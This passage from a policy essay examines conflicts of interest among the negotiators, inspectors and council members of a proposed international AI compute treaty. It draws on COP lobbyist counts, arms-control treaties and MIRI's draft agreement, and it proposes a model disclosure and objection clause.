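| COP27 (2022) | 636 people | Fossil fuel lobbyists |
| COP28 (2023) | At least 2,456 people | Fossil fuel lobbyists, from the longer public list |
| COP29 (2024) | At least 1,773 people | Fossil fuel lobbyists |
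| COP30 (2025) | 1,602 people | Fossil fuel lobbyists |
| COP31 (2026) | 103 groups with 501 people | Groups with poor records on climate lobbying, including banks, farming and technology companies |

These numbers don't show the trend reliably. The count almost quadrupled at COP28, but that was the first year the list covered every type of badge, so some of the increase may be people who had attended earlier COPs without being listed. The COP31 figure isn't comparable, because the coalition chose groups by their lobbying scores. Using another definition, the Center for International Environmental Law found 700 lobbyists for carbon capture alone at COP31, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Szare eminencje na szczycie klimatycznym. Branża naftowa w zakulisowych negocjacjach*.

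A rule that applied only to official negotiating delegations would have covered just 31 of the 501 people at COP31, or 6 per cent. Another 222 had overflow badges, 203 came through non-governmental organisations and 45 were guests of Türkiye, the host.

The European Commission ran into this problem. At COP29 and COP30 it gave its own passes only to people representing EU institutions, yet Transparency International's *COP Talks* found 63 people with fossil fuel links on the COP30 delegations of nine member states. "Fossil fuel links" is a broad category here, since most of them worked for utilities, finance or infrastructure firms, not oil and gas companies. Public criticism may have had some effect since. The campaigner Sabido (2026) reports in *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure* that EU governments brought fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31, although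 France and Belgium still brought some.

None of these counts shows that anyone changed a text. An oil company representative told Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) that the industry attends to help find practical alternatives, and the article notes that attendance doesn't prove influence. But the climate process has no rule for dealing with a conflict of interest once someone has disclosed it, so a delegate can write "oil company" on the form and still attend the meeting.

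### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly set stricter terms for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which it created in August 2025 to summarise research for governments. No more than two of the panel's 40 members may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and nominees must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The secretary-general recommends the members and the General Assembly appoints them.

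The limit on affiliations stops one company from dominating the panel, but not an industry. Twenty AI companies with two employees each could in theory fill all 40 seats. The appointing bodies would have to prevent that. Because the panel is new, it is not yet clear how strictly they will treat a disclosed conflict.

The objection about sovereignty is weaker here because members serve in a personal capacity and no state loses representation if the UN turns down a candidate. A compute agreement could use the same terms for its expert bodies, such as a panel that revises a FLOP ceiling, but not for national representatives, whose job is to speak for a government.

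### Governors, national authorities and contact points

A state still needs a representative after it signs an agreement, often for decades. Under most treaties, it names an office for this role and chooses freely who fills it.

The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has 35 member countries. The outgoing board designates some of them each year, chiefly those most advanced in nuclear technology, and the agency's General Conference elects the rest for two-year terms. Each country names its own governor, often its ambassador in Vienna, and can replace them without asking the others. Following instructions from home is part of a governor's job, but it would be a conflict of interest for the agency's director general, who may not take instructions from any government. An agreement on compute would need separate rules for the two roles.

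The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to designate or establish a national authority, which deals with the treaty's organisation and with other parties. Each party must tell the organisation which authority it has chosen when the convention takes effect for that party. In the United States, the State Department has this role. Because the authority is an institution, its staff can change without notice to other countries. The convention leaves the choice of institution to each state, so a government could pick the ministry that promotes its chemical industry. The equivalent for compute would be a technology ministry that subsidises data centres and also reports on them.

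The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states object to inspectors. The organisation that runs it sends each party a list of names, and a party has 30 days to reject any of them in writing. A rejected inspector doesn't work in that country, but inspections continue with others. Governments accepted this rule for people who would enter their factories, so they might accept a similar one for foreign officials who would see where their chips are.

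States usually name an office to handle emergency communications. Under the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, each party tells the IAEA and the other parties which office sends and receives warnings. The office has to be reachable at all times, and the party has to report any change. A party can therefore replace its contact point with one message, whereas a new signatory entity at Intelsat had to take over its predecessor's obligations. When the United States and China name the staff of their AI incident channel, each side should also ask who in the other's office decides whether to send an alert, and whether that person has ties to the company that caused the incident.

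### Who would sit on a superintelligence council

The most detailed proposal for a compute treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to stop the development of AI much smarter than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which some existing models already exceed, and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP.

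Article III of the draft sets up an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. It sets policy and the budget, approves special inspections and appoints a Director-General, who runs the technical body. The technical body tracks chips, checks how owners use them and proposes changes to the technical rules. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

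The article names the states on the council but doesn't specify which official represents each one, how a state replaces its official or what interests officials must declare. This gap is reasonable, since Scher and colleagues call the draft illustrative and leave many details to later annexes. But the draft gives a few people a lot of power, so an annex on their interests would be worth writing early.

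The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the council can recall them. If recall needs consensus like other council decisions, either country could keep a Director-General whom the other no longer trusted. For example, if China learned that the Director-General's family owned shares in an American chip designer, and the United States saw no problem, China could veto individual decisions but couldn't remove the Director-General. The Director-General can also change a training limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, and the change lasts 30 days before the council has to approve it. A sudden cut in the limit could stop one company's training run for a month while its rival finished.

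Conflicts of interest may matter even more for inspectors. A training run between the two limits needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either can refuse. Developers must also give the technical body supervised access to all their training code and data. Inspectors can't remove storage devices, but they can remember what they saw. An inspector who hoped to work for a competing AI company could delay a rival's training run and learn its methods.

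### A model clause

A compute agreement could deal with these problems in one clause of five paragraphs:

1. Each party names its lead representative, a deputy, its advisers, its inspectors and its round-the-clock contact office at least 30 days before they start work. The notice gives each person's employer and role, and the secretariat publishes it. This applies to everyone who attends on a government badge.
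2. Each person declares every job, directorship, shareholding, promise of stock and job negotiation in the past two years with a company that designs, makes, sells or rents out AI chips, or that trains models above the reporting threshold. They also declare their spouse's. Other parties receive the declaration in confidence, and nobody may decline to answer.
3. Nobody may lead a delegation, vote, inspect or decide on alerts while they work for such a company, sit on its board or own more than $15,000 of its shares. Company staff may attend as technical advisers, but they leave when the parties discuss limits, quotas or inspection sites.
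4. Another party may object within 14 days of learning of an interest that breaks these rules. It may not object to a person's opinions or nationality. The sending state has 14 days to replace the person, give them other work or explain why the objection is wrong. If the two still disagree, each picks one member of a panel, those two pick a third, and the panel decides within 30 days.
5. A state may replace its people at any time by giving notice, and must do so within 30 days if the panel upholds an objection. The deputy takes over as soon as another party objects. The state keeps its seat and vote, and whatever the person has already signed stays valid.

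The first two paragraphs close gaps in the climate rules, which let people attend on overflow badges or call themselves guests. The third uses "may not" where the tobacco guidelines use "should". The last sentence stops a state that regrets a deal from escaping it on the grounds that its own negotiator owned shares.

An objection could take 88 days to resolve, about half the time between two six-monthly chip counts, so the deputy takes over at once. A state could abuse this rule by objecting to a skilled opponent just to remove her for a round. The agreement could discourage such objections by letting the panel reinstate her immediately if no evidence supports the objection.

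Some governments will refuse, with good reason, to tell a rival what their negotiators own. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of an official's debts and investments to pressure her. The clause therefore covers only chip and AI companies, and leaves debts, relationships and other income to domestic screening. A government that still found this too much could instead offer a signed statement that each person meets the requirements in the third paragraph. This would be weaker, but the other side could hold the government responsible if the statement proved false.

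False declarations will be hard to prove. A state that learned of hidden shares from an intercepted email might keep quiet to avoid revealing how it knew.

### If the state owns the chipmaker

Suppose one company makes all of a country's AI chips, and the state owns 60 per cent of it. The finance ministry holds the state's shares, and the technology ministry chooses the chief executive. The government names its deputy technology minister as lead representative. He owns no shares, but he has an unpaid seat on the company's board.

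The third paragraph rules him out because of his board seat. He resigns from the board, the government names him again, and the paragraph no longer excludes him. But his ministry still chooses the company's chief executive, and his promotion depends on meeting a chip production target. A clause written for Nvidia's shareholders would cover neither conflict.

The parties could add a rule that bars people from leading, voting, inspecting or deciding on alerts if they vote the state's shares, help choose the company's managers, or depend on the company's results for pay or promotion. The government would then have to send someone else, perhaps from the foreign ministry, and use the deputy minister as an adviser. The tobacco guidelines offer some support for this rule because they apply to employees of public and semi-public bodies (WHO FCTC, 2014).

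In a country where the cabinet directs both the ministries and the company, the wider rule could exclude almost every senior official. The parties would need to exempt heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers, who can bind the state anyway. For everyone else, the rule should exclude a person who helps run the company, but not someone who only works for the government that owns it.

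Even a foreign ministry official would represent a state that profits from chips. If an inspection rule cost the company $100 million in profit, the state's share of the loss would be $60 million. But a government may legitimately weigh its own revenue in a negotiation, as it would with oil or fish, and declaring that interest doesn't remove it. States with private chipmakers can also have this interest. The United States arranged to take a share of Nvidia's revenue from some chip sales to China, so an American negotiator who agreed to stop those sales would give up government income.

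The other parties can fairly demand reliable information. When the deputy minister tells them that the factory made 200,000 chips last year, he is passing on a figure from a company his ministry oversees. The agreement should treat that figure exactly like one from Nvidia and let inspectors check it against the factory's production and shipping records.
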